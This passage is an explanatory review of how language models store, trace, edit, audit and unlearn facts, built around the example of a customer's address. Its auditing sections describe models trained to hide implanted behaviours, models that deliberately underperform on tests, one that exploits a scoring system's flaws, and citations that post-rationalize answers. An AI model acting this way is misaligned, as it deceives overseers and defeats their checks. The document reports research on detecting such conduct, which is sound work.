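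Their own editor, StableEdit, begins with some practice edits to get a good estimate. After 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Llama 3 8B, it answered 72.4% of the edited questions and 66.9% of the rephrased ones, up from 24.9% and 35.5% before editing. General language ability stayed close to the original in a test with 30,000 edits. The score on unrelated questions also rose, from 38.9% to 53.8%, so part of the gain may come from the model learning the expected answer format. When Ma and colleagues removed normalization from StableEdit on Mistral 7B, reliability fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, its level before editing, which shows that the edits had no effect rather than causing the model to collapse.

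These results don't refute the comparisons with retrieval, because the main tests by Liu and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues set editors against other editors. The scoring also seems more generous. An unedited Llama 3 8B scores 36.8% on zsRE in Ma and colleagues' test, whereas Ren and colleagues' unedited reasoning model scores 3%. Even among tests without retrieval, the same editor can look excellent or useless. Here is AlphaEdit's reliability on zsRE with Llama 3 8B:

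| Test | Number of edits | Edits per batch | Reliability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | 100 | 90.6 |
| Ma and colleagues | 20,000 | 100 | 86.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 19,086 | 1 | 22.3 |

The most obvious difference is the batch size. Yang and colleagues likewise found that MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in one batch. A company that edits weights should probably collect address changes and apply them together, although this leaves some addresses out of date for a while. Batching isn't always enough, however, since AlphaEdit reached only 6.4% on another dataset, FEVER, with the same batches of 100 in Ma and colleagues' tests.

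### A trained adapter that beats a search

One experiment does favour storing facts in the weights over retrieving them. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) trained an adapter on 15 documents for a small Gemma 4 model compressed to 4 bits per weight. The adapted model answered 84.2% of questions about facts in the documents without their text in the prompt. The same model without the adapter answered 58.9% when given the top five passages from BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question.

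Poor search explains only a small part of this gap. When Figuerola Hurtado gave the unadapted model the correct passage every time, it still scored only 65.6%. Perfect search therefore closed about 7 of the 25 points, and the other 18 or so remained even with the correct passage.

Training and scoring probably account for much of the remainder. The adapter trained on eight versions of a question about each claim in the documents, and the test used two more. It had also learned to reply in the short form of the reference answers. The other model had no such practice, and the scoring rule compares wording, so it could mark a correct paraphrase wrong. Figuerola Hurtado acknowledges that the rule favours the adapter. A fairer test would train both models to answer in the same style and have a judge score the meaning of their answers.

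The experiment is more informative about how to train an adapter. Shortening the reference answers to six words or fewer and dropping trivia raised overall accuracy from 57.7% to 85.7%, more than any change to the adapter's design. Larger collections also need larger adapters. At rank 64, the adapter correctly answered 71% of questions about 25 documents but only 50% about 50 documents. Doubling the rank raised accuracy on the 50 documents to 64%. The best adapter for 99 documents took up 1.65 gigabytes. Figuerola Hurtado ran each setting once and didn't test whether the adapters damaged other abilities.

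Such an adapter might suit a product manual that rarely changes and that people ask predictable questions about. It suits customer addresses less well, because the main training stage took at least an hour for 15 documents, and the company would have to repeat some of it whenever a customer moved.

### Facts with a planned lifetime

All these methods try to keep a fact until someone changes it. But if Keller mentions that she is staying at a hotel this week, the assistant should stop relying on that by next month. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) built an adapter for Qwen3-1.7B in which facts fade on a schedule.

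The adapter has rank 32, so its matrix B has 32 columns, and the system stores each fact in two of them. That gives 496 possible pairs. Each column i has a lifespan τᵢ, and after Δt days without a new fact the system shrinks the column:

Bᵢ ← Bᵢ · exp(−Δt/τᵢ)

With τ = 25 days, the column keeps 37% of its original size after 25 days and 5% after 75. With τ = 20,000 days, it keeps 98% after a year. A small controller network takes each new fact and the user's history as input and determines whether to store the fact, how many training steps to use and which lifespan to assign. A second adapter is trained to answer "Unknown" when the stored trace is weak or missing.

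Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested the system on 15 invented users with about 600 events each. Some questions asked for facts that were still valid, and others asked for facts that had expired, where "Unknown" was the right answer. The score averages accuracy over five kinds of fact, from permanent ones to what someone had for lunch:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Adapter trained to retain everything | 0.42 |
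| Retrieval with a memory manager, similar computing cost | 0.50 |
| Retrieval with a trained memory manager | 0.55 |
| Adapter with planned decay | 0.56 |
| Retrieval given the true expiry data, 1.7-billion-weight model | 0.64 |
| Retrieval given the true expiry data, 122-billion-weight model | 0.82 |

The adapter with planned decay and the trained retrieval manager are effectively tied, because the difference of 0.01 is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The last two rows indicate that knowing when a fact expires is the hard part. An operator who knows the expiry date can write it into a record, as Zep does with its end dates, without changing the weights.

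Planned decay works least well for long-lasting facts, such as a home address. On these, the adapter scored 0.40, compared with 0.65 when the system stored everything firmly and never chose a lifespan. The adapter does worse because facts share columns. Each fact uses a pair of columns, any pair overlaps with 60 of the other 495 pairs, and a new fact overwrites the lifespan of both columns it uses. If the hotel is stored in one of the columns that hold Keller's address, part of the address starts to fade on the hotel's schedule. Reserving 32 extra columns for long-lasting facts raised the overall score to 0.59 but doubled the storage to 22 megabytes per user.

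Exponential decay also never reaches zero, so even after the assistant starts answering "Unknown", a small trace of the hotel fact stays in the columns until other facts overwrite it.

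## Can an answer be traced to its source?

Suppose Anna Keller complains that the assistant gave her Lyon address to a courier, and asks where it got the address. The company may need to answer three separate questions: which text was in the model's prompt, which text contains the address, and which text caused the model to answer "Lyon".

In the worst case, the answer differs depending on whether we ask which records were in the prompt, which of them contains the claim, or which text caused the model to make it. Suppose the search put two records in the prompt, Keller's letter with her new address and a note about a delayed parcel. Only the letter contains the claim that she lives in Lyon. But the model answered "Lyon" because of a web page in its training data, which lists Keller as a member of a Lyon choir but doesn't mention where she lives. Because of that page, the model would have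 given the same answer even if the letter had named another city.

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers use "attribution" for two of these relations. The paper calls a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it influenced the model to produce that output. A corroborative source helps someone check an address, but an engineer who wants to stop the model from repeating a wrong address needs the contributive source.

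### Logs and citations

With retrieval memory, a log can show what was in the prompt. For each answer, the log should record the question, the time, the model version and the exact wording of every retrieved passage, since someone may later edit the stored record. Ding and colleagues define the provenance of a stored item as its source, its timestamp and the transformation that produced it. The transformation matters when a language model has condensed Keller's letter into a one-line fact, because the model may have introduced the mistake at that step.

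A log lists everything the model could have used. To narrow this down, many systems have the model cite a numbered passage after each sentence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. A model might answer from its weights and then cite whichever passage agrees. They call this post-rationalization, and the resulting citation looks the same as a faithful one.

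Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that its developer trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, from the answer, added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage came from a random document, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. These percentages apply only to the altered passages, so they don't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

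Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and found lower rates. When they planted four words in a relevant but uncited passage, the model moved its citation to that passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on questions about web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary, the model cited that summary instead. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards mainly for correct answers, did no better.

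They also show that such a test can easily mislead. They planted words in passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer, then counted any citation of those passages. The citation rate was 79–90%. Without the planted words it was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the model cited.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that in their main result the model may simply be following instructions, since it was told to answer from the passages and the planted words are in the cartoon summary. The test also doesn't show whether the answer came from the weights, because the model may have taken it from the Ledger article and then attached the wrong number.

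Evidence from inside a model suggests that answering and citing can be partly separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a question with either a relevant or an irrelevant one-sentence document. They swapped internal vectors between the two runs to see which ones changed the model's preference for starting a citation. An important signal was whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The vectors at the answer mattered less than one would expect if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Amplifying the parts of the model involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. In the Keller example, the model could cite the note about the parcel just because it contains her name.

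### Changing the fact in the passages

A more direct test is to change the fact and see whether the answer changes too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers that shared a number, usually a year, with the retrieved passages. They replaced the number everywhere in the passages and asked again. If the model gave the new number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the old one, they counted the claim as coming from its weights.

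Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from the models' weights. The rate was lowest for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, reached 13.3% for the 14-billion version, and was highest for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion weights, 89–100% of these claims still carried a citation. An earlier version of the test left passage titles unchanged, so a model could read the correct year in a heading. This mistake raised the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2% to 18.7%.

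The result also depends on how far the new year is from the true one:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B, claims from the weights (%) | Qwen2.5-14B, claims from the weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the first row is probably the best guide to ordinary use. Even there, the test only measures which source the model follows when the passages and the weights conflict. When they agree, the model may draw on both.

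A private address like Keller's should again be among the easier cases. When Qwen2.5-7B couldn't produce the number without the passages, 2.9% of its claims came from the weights, compared with 13.2% when it could.

Automatic citation checkers don't catch claims that came from the answering model's weights instead of the cited passage. They typically use a second model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues gave one such checker pairs of claims, one from the weights and one from the passages. It rated the claim from the weights as less supported about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument holds for ordinary passages, but in their test the passages contradicted the claims from the weights, so the checker should have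 detected that the years didn't match.

Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages worked better, at 79%, but not well enough to be useful. At best, 45% of the claims flagged this way came from the weights. The comparison detects claims the model could have made without the passages, but Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passage for 191 of 220 such claims.

Another approach is to remove one passage at a time and look for changes in the answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that does this and also stores each question's retrieved passages and citations. In its worked example with a 3-billion-weight model, one cited passage had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. The count of seven is weak evidence of influence, because the system's threshold labels about half the passages as influential by design, and even a change of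 wording counts. Removal can also miss real influence. If Keller's letter and an invoice both give the Lyon address, removing either one doesn't change the answer, even if the model relied on them.

### Searching the training text

There is no retrieval log for a fact in pretrained weights, but a provider that has kept all its training data can search it for the wording of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The largest of these models has 32 billion weights, and its training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

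Reading all the training text for every answer would take too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text and keeps those with the rarest tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many words they share with the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

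If the assistant writes "Anna Keller lives in Lyon" and a training page contains that sentence, the tool can find the page. But the page might be about a different Anna Keller, or the model might have learned the fact elsewhere. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

A failed search doesn't prove much either, because the source may word the fact differently, as in "Keller, a resident of Lyon". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar problem in code. After the researchers renamed variables, OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a competing method on those longer than 15. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. People without access to the training data can't run this search and have to rely on statistical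 tests such as membership inference.

### Estimating influence

Influence estimation asks how the answer would have changed if a given passage had been missing from the training data. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the passage, which is far too expensive to do for each one. The usual approximation is

influence of passage m on answer q ≈ g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_m

Here g_m is the gradient of the model's loss on the passage, and g_q is the gradient of its loss on the answer. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move in each direction. Training on a passage moves the weights so that the passage becomes more probable, and the formula estimates how much the same movement raised the answer's probability. H⁻¹ reduces the contribution of directions in which the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the training data limits how far the weights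 can move in those directions.

For a model with only two weights, suppose g_q = (0.4, 0.2), g_m = (0.4, 0.1), and H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The influence is 0.4 × 0.4 / 4 + 0.2 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.06. Without the passage, the loss on "Lyon" would be about 0.06 higher, so if the model now gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.50, that probability would fall to 0.50 × e^(−0.06) ≈ 0.47.

H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion weights, so nobody can compute it exactly. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced an approximation called TrackStar. It compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, estimates H from the gradients themselves and scales every result to the same length. The scores can therefore rank passages but no longer predict an exact change in loss. Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar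 to an 8-billion-weight model and all 365 million passages of its training data, and the compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. OLMo's training data has almost nine times as many documents as that dataset has passages.

In a test on 5,415 facts, BM25, the standard word search, was better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact. Its top ten results included at least one such passage for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. One extra training step on a passage raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 points for BM25's. This comparison may favour TrackStar, because it selects passages whose gradients point towards the right answer, and a training step follows the gradient. The test also measures the effect of adding a passage at the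 end of training rather than leaving it out from the start.

Many influential passages don't state the fact. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor who shares his first name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages mention only the answer, which may make the model more likely to guess it. The choir page in the Keller example would be an influence of this kind. The overlap between influential passages and those that state the fact grew with model size and training length but remained incomplete at 8 billion weights.

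### Models that name their sources from memory

An alternative to searching the training data afterwards is to train a model to name the sources of what it learned. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B further training on documents with titles. In the simple version, the title follows the text. In the version called active indexing, another language model also writes many questions and answers. Some questions name a document and ask about its content, and others require an answer that cites the right titles. These questions and answers added about seven times as much text as the documents contained.

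The table gives the percentage of correct citations. For the first two sets, a citation is correct if the document supports the claim. For the other two, it must point to the one document the question is based on.

| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the documents | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title after the text | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
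| Active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Wikipedia titles are often just the name of the subject, so a model can guess them. GPT-4.1, prompted with a few examples, scored 23.0% on Wikipedia but 0% on web pages and scientific papers. Comparing it with Huang and colleagues' own models isn't quite fair, because they could restrict only their own models to titles that exist.

The invented documents are the most informative case because no model had seen them before, so a correct title almost certainly names the text the model learned the fact from. For a fact that appears on hundreds of pages, a correct title shows only that the document supports the claim, as with a citation from retrieval. About three in four citations were wrong on the invented documents, so the company couldn't use this method to settle a complaint.

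### Labels for adapters and edits

Facts that an operator adds after pretraining are easier to trace if someone keeps records. The operator can label an adapter made only from Keller's letter with the letter's identifier and date, and with the version of the hypernetwork that produced the adapter. The label covers the whole letter, so it doesn't identify which sentence supplied the fact. The operator can also test the adapter's effect by detaching it and asking the question again. If the answer changes from "Lyon" to "Basel", the adapter made the difference. If the model still answers "Lyon", it had another source for the fact, and the test can't show which one it used.

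Merging adapters can break the link between an answer and its source document. When an operator joins adapters by stacking their matrices, each document keeps its own rows of A and columns of B, so a list of row numbers is enough to record which document each part came from. But if the operator multiplies each adapter's B and A and adds the products into one matrix, the parts can't be recovered from the sum alone, just as a total of 5 could come from 2 and 3 or from 1 and 4. Latent Merger never produces separate adapters, so there are no parts to label. In both cases, the operator can name the documents that went into the merged adapter but not the one behind a particular answer.

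When an edit is made directly in the weights, nothing in them identifies its source or the person who made it. A ROME edit, for example, changes the numbers in a matrix but not its shape. The company therefore needs an update log with the new statement, the record it came from, who approved it, when, and which editor and layer they used. The log can also include the update itself. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors that make up a ROME edit hold 4,096 and 14,336 numbers, which take about 37 kilobytes at two bytes each, and a MEMIT batch takes more space.

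An engineer can use the stored vectors to subtract Keller's edit from a copy of the model and check whether the answer changes. This works best if hers is the most recent edit, because any later edits were calculated with hers in place. Subtracting it may disturb them too, and a change in the answer might then have more than one cause.

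## Can anyone read off what the weights have absorbed?

An update log is useful only if someone kept it and nobody altered it. If the company downloaded its model from a public site, or a former engineer edited the weights without recording the change, an engineer who wants to learn what the model now holds about Anna Keller has to examine its weights, the vectors it computes while running, and its answers.

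The task is much easier with a copy of the model from before the change. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones immediately exposes a ROME edit, because only one matrix differs, and the difference has rank one. Restoring the old matrix undoes the edit. But the subtraction doesn't reveal which fact changed, and often nobody has the old copy.

### Detecting an edited fact

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests whether a classifier can tell edited facts from facts that a model learned in training. For each fact, the classifier receives the last layer's vector at the end of a prompt such as "Anna Keller lives in" and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. A model edited with ROME tends to give the new answer a far higher probability than it gives the answers for ordinary facts, and the classifier can detect this difference.

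The classifier learned from 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table gives its F1 scores on GPT-J, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) with recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged). MALMEN is an editor that uses a hypernetwork to make many edits at once.

| Editor | F1 on zsRE (%) | F1 on CounterFact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance level) | 48.0 | 46.2 |
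| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 |

An engineer can make the classifier's training examples by editing the public model that a suspect model was built from. A classifier trained on ROME edits to GPT-2 XL scored 95% on a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, almost the same as on GPT-2 XL. But the engineer has to know which editing method was used, and the classifier may fail on a different set of facts. For MALMEN edits to GPT-J, a classifier trained on zsRE scored only 25.9% on CounterFact.

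Someone also has to supply the list of facts to check, and a long list produces many false alarms. The best result in the table was 98.6% precision and 97.4% recall. If half the test facts were edited, as the chance-level scores suggest, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At that rate, a company that checked 10,000 addresses, ten of them edited, would find nearly all ten, along with about 140 false alarms.

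### Recovering the new answer and undoing the edit

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, work without a list of suspect facts. Their method, EditScope, gives the model five meaningless tokens instead of a question. It then trains the unedited weights of one layer until the model outputs the new answer, such as "Lyon", in response to an edited matrix. The training set is 600 matrices, each with one known edit.

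On new ROME edits, EditScope identified the inserted answer 96.5% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 91.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was only a few points lower for kinds of facts that were absent from the training set. On MEMIT edits, accuracy was 91.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 66.2% for Mistral-7B. On AlphaEdit edits, it was below 3%, probably because AlphaEdit makes the inserted answer less dominant in the weights. Youssef and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the edited relation, such as birthplace or employer. On Llama 3 8B, it was right 92.4% of the time when choosing between two relations and 26.6% when choosing among 30. Neither method identifies the subject, so an engineer might learn that an edit changed someone's city to Lyon but not which person it concerned.

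The method is meant for cases where the original matrix is missing, but the researchers made their 600 examples by editing the original model. An engineer without the original model would need another way to produce such examples.

Youssef and colleagues reverse an edit by splitting the edited matrix into components with singular value decomposition and deleting the strongest ones. Suppose the original matrix has entries 3, 2 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 10 in the third diagonal position. The edit is now the strongest component, so deleting that component restores the original matrix exactly. If the edit had added only 1, deleting the strongest component would remove the original 3 and leave the edit in place.

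They tested this on 310 ROME edits, counting an answer as restored if the next token matched the original model's:

| Model | Components deleted | Original answer restored (%) | New answer remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Deleting 15 components from edited Llama models left their scores on six general tests about the same. This is surprising because Zhang and colleagues found that noise in the strongest directions does serious harm, though the deletion here affected only one matrix. Reversing AlphaEdit's edits required deleting far more components. Restoring 64% of the original answers in Llama 3 8B meant deleting 2,162 of a possible 4,096 from each edited matrix.

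Deleting components also removes edits that the company wanted to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tests a way to reverse chosen edits while preserving the others. None of these methods helps if someone planted the false statement in the prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) examines this case.

### Comparing activations before and after training

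Fine-tuning changes far more weights than an edit does, so there is no single update to isolate. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare a model's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning. They run both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and average the difference in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens.

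To interpret this average difference, they insert it into a prompt that leads the model to output the words the vector stands for. They also add it to the model's vectors while the model generates text, which pushes the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning. When they did this with a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced something resembling a baking manual.

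An agent based on GPT-5 then used these outputs, plus five prompts to each version of the model, to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the differences. It earned one of the top two grades, which required specific details, for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent. If the company had fine-tuned its model on customer files, an auditor would probably discover that the files were about customers' addresses, but not that Keller's file listed Lyon.

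The auditor doesn't need the model's exact predecessor, since the agent did about as well with a version from before the model's chat training. But the trace depends on the training texts sharing a subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably, although most of the models still learned the false facts fairly well. Broad training of the kind used to make chat assistants left little or no trace. Someone can therefore easily hide what a model learned, and an ordinary varied training set may hide it by accident.

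### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. They produce thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with known content, and then train a single adapter that makes any of these versions answer a fixed question correctly. The method requires access to the weights and an adapter made for the same base model.

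In one test, each version had learned to bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt contained a secret code. The reporting adapter trained on 4,660 versions and then had to name the topics of 100 new ones. On Qwen3-4B, its answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 when the researchers asked the model what it had been trained on.

A second test comes closer to the case of Keller's letter. Each version learned 100 invented news stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The reporting adapter then had to give the headline, which none of the stories contained, and it scored 4.22. But a hundred stories about one event leave a much stronger imprint than one letter, and a headline is less specific than an address.

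The reporting adapters were also very specialized. The one trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on news stories, and the one trained on news scored 1.22 on hidden topics. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret codes instead of the topics, it got none of 100 right.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made the reports more general by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and about 680 versions with many kinds of implanted behaviour. They tested the result on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have concerning behaviours and not to confess them. An auditing agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent could make ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was correct, so an auditor would still have to find out which guess was right.

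The adapter also produces false reports. For two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses. It reported the same for models that did not, in 15.8% of responses. Another model had learned 52 related behaviours that served one hidden aim, to exploit flaws in an automatic scoring system. The adapter revealed 16 of the behaviours but never the aim.

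In both studies, the researchers had chosen and implanted what the model was supposed to report. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to unintended side effects, using 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. Its adapters learned to report whether fine-tuning had made a model more or less willing to help with harmful requests, and this worked to some extent on new models and new types of request. All three studies tested reports about topics, events or behaviour, and reliably listing the individual facts a model has picked up would require a far more precise method.

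### Questioning a document adapter

An adapter is easier to read if a hypernetwork made it from one document. An engineer who finds an unlabelled adapter file can attach it to the right base model and ask questions. Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) did this with Doc-to-LoRA adapters in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*. When they attached an adapter made from an Italian pasta recipe, Mistral-7B correctly named the cheese as Pecorino Romano.

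They also blended adapters. When they used a blend halfway between the adapters for the pasta recipe and a Japanese noodle soup recipe, the model described udon in a creamy Parmesan sauce. Neither recipe contained cream, so a fluent answer can contain details that no source document supplied. In a larger test on Qwen3-4B, they averaged the representations of physics papers from the same field and asked the model to name the field. Judges accepted 73.3% of the names, but none for groups of randomly chosen papers, which suggests that the names came from the adapters rather than from the model's general tendency to produce plausible field names.

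Naming a field is much easier than recovering an address. Mansuri and colleagues assume that an adapter represents its document faithfully, so their results don't measure how often a specific detail comes out wrong. If Charakorn and colleagues are right that their hypernetwork treats every question as being about the document, an adapter made from the note about Keller's parcel might also lead the model to invent a city for her. The engineer should ask the same question about people who can't be in the document and see whether the model invents cities for them too.

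### Does the model treat the fact as true?

A model might answer "Lyon" to a direct question but not use that fact anywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines the depth of a belief by three measurable properties: whether the model uses the statement in related tasks, whether it maintains the statement when challenged, and whether its internal vectors for the statement resemble those for true statements.

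Researchers implanted 24 false statements in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the most effective of 20 written for each statement. The second was editing the weights with AlphaEdit. The third was fine-tuning an adapter on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 generated documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that took the statement for granted.

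One of the false statements was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test indirect use, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had the statement in the prompt or had trained on the documents usually relied on it, while edited models often didn't. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because each statement came with several paragraphs of background that the researchers had to break into single-sentence edits. But the result fits Ren and colleagues' finding that edits rarely carry over to questions that depend on them.

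To challenge the model, the researchers told it that its recent fine-tuning had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had it look for errors in a text containing the false statement, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. After these challenges, prompted models often went back to the truth, but models trained on documents mostly kept the false statement unless it was absurd. Longer reasoning, tested on Qwen3-32B with up to 1,200 tokens, made no consistent difference.

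No single question is enough to tell whether a model treats a statement as true, because the same model can pass one test and fail another. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, one model used this law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Internal probes don't resolve the question either. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's vectors, in this case to separate true statements from false ones. A standard probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted statements as true, whether they came from prompts or documents, so it did not distinguish statements the model abandoned under pressure from those it kept.

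Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 implanted false statements, 20 implanted true ones and 20 statements they had not implanted. They trained it on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each. The probe caught most of the falsehoods implanted through documents but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training. A false address for a private person is at least as plausible, so the probe would probably miss that too. Even when a probe separates an implanted statement from genuine knowledge, it may only be detecting the style of the generated documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

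Training on documents requires a separate run for every fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) instead uses one fine-tuning run to teach a model to treat any specially tagged statement in its prompt as something it learned in training. The method came close to document training on some tests and fell short on others, and it improved as the number of training facts grew.

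### What "I don't know" is worth as evidence

Suppose a user asks the assistant where Anna Keller lives, and it says that it doesn't know. Her address may not be in the weights. It may be there but hard to recall with that wording, as Calderon and colleagues found for many Wikipedia facts. Or someone may have trained the model to decline to answer.

Several of these experiments show that such an answer proves little. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents about events later than the models' original training data, but when asked about those events, the models still declined to answer about 20% of the time on the grounds that the events were too recent. Goel and colleagues had not trained their news models to hide anything, yet the models scored 1.00, the lowest possible score, when asked directly which headline they had learned. When asked to write a short news story, the same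 models included the event and extra details.

Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench models trained to conceal an implanted behaviour. Neither direct questioning nor attempts to trick the models ever got them to reveal it. With a reporting adapter attached, they described the behaviour correctly in 22% and 26% of responses. In tests on Qwen3 models, the success rate with the adapter rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% at 14 billion, but without the adapter it stayed below 10% at every size.

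The engineer should therefore test whether the fact affects the model's output, for example by giving it the original text of Keller's letter up to the name of the city, or by asking it to fill in a delivery label. If "Lyon" appears far more often for Keller than for invented customers, the model holds some information about her, whatever it outputs when asked directly. If the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 4% for Keller and about 4% for a hundred invented names, the test has found no sign of her address.

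## Does unlearning remove a fact or only hide it?

Anna Keller now asks the company to erase her address. If the model learned the address in training, the cleanest solution is to delete her documents from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this exact unlearning and the new model the retrained reference. Its weights are

θ_r = the θ that minimizes L(θ; D \ D_f)

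where L is the training loss, D is the original training data and D_f is the forget set. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, use this model as the standard for cheaper methods. An unlearned model should behave like θ_r on the forget set and about as well as the original model on everything else.

When someone asks where Keller lives, the retrained reference may guess Zurich because her surname is common there, rather than answer "I don't know". It may even answer "Lyon" if the web page about her Lyon choir is still in the data. Retraining removes the influence of documents, so someone first has to find every document that gives the address away. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, point out that a model matching the reference may invent an address, while a fixed "I don't know"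 doesn't match the reference and may reveal that someone removed something.

### Retraining only part of the system

Sharded training reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. In SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a 2021 method, the operator splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions. The operator also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time and saves the model's weights before adding each slice.

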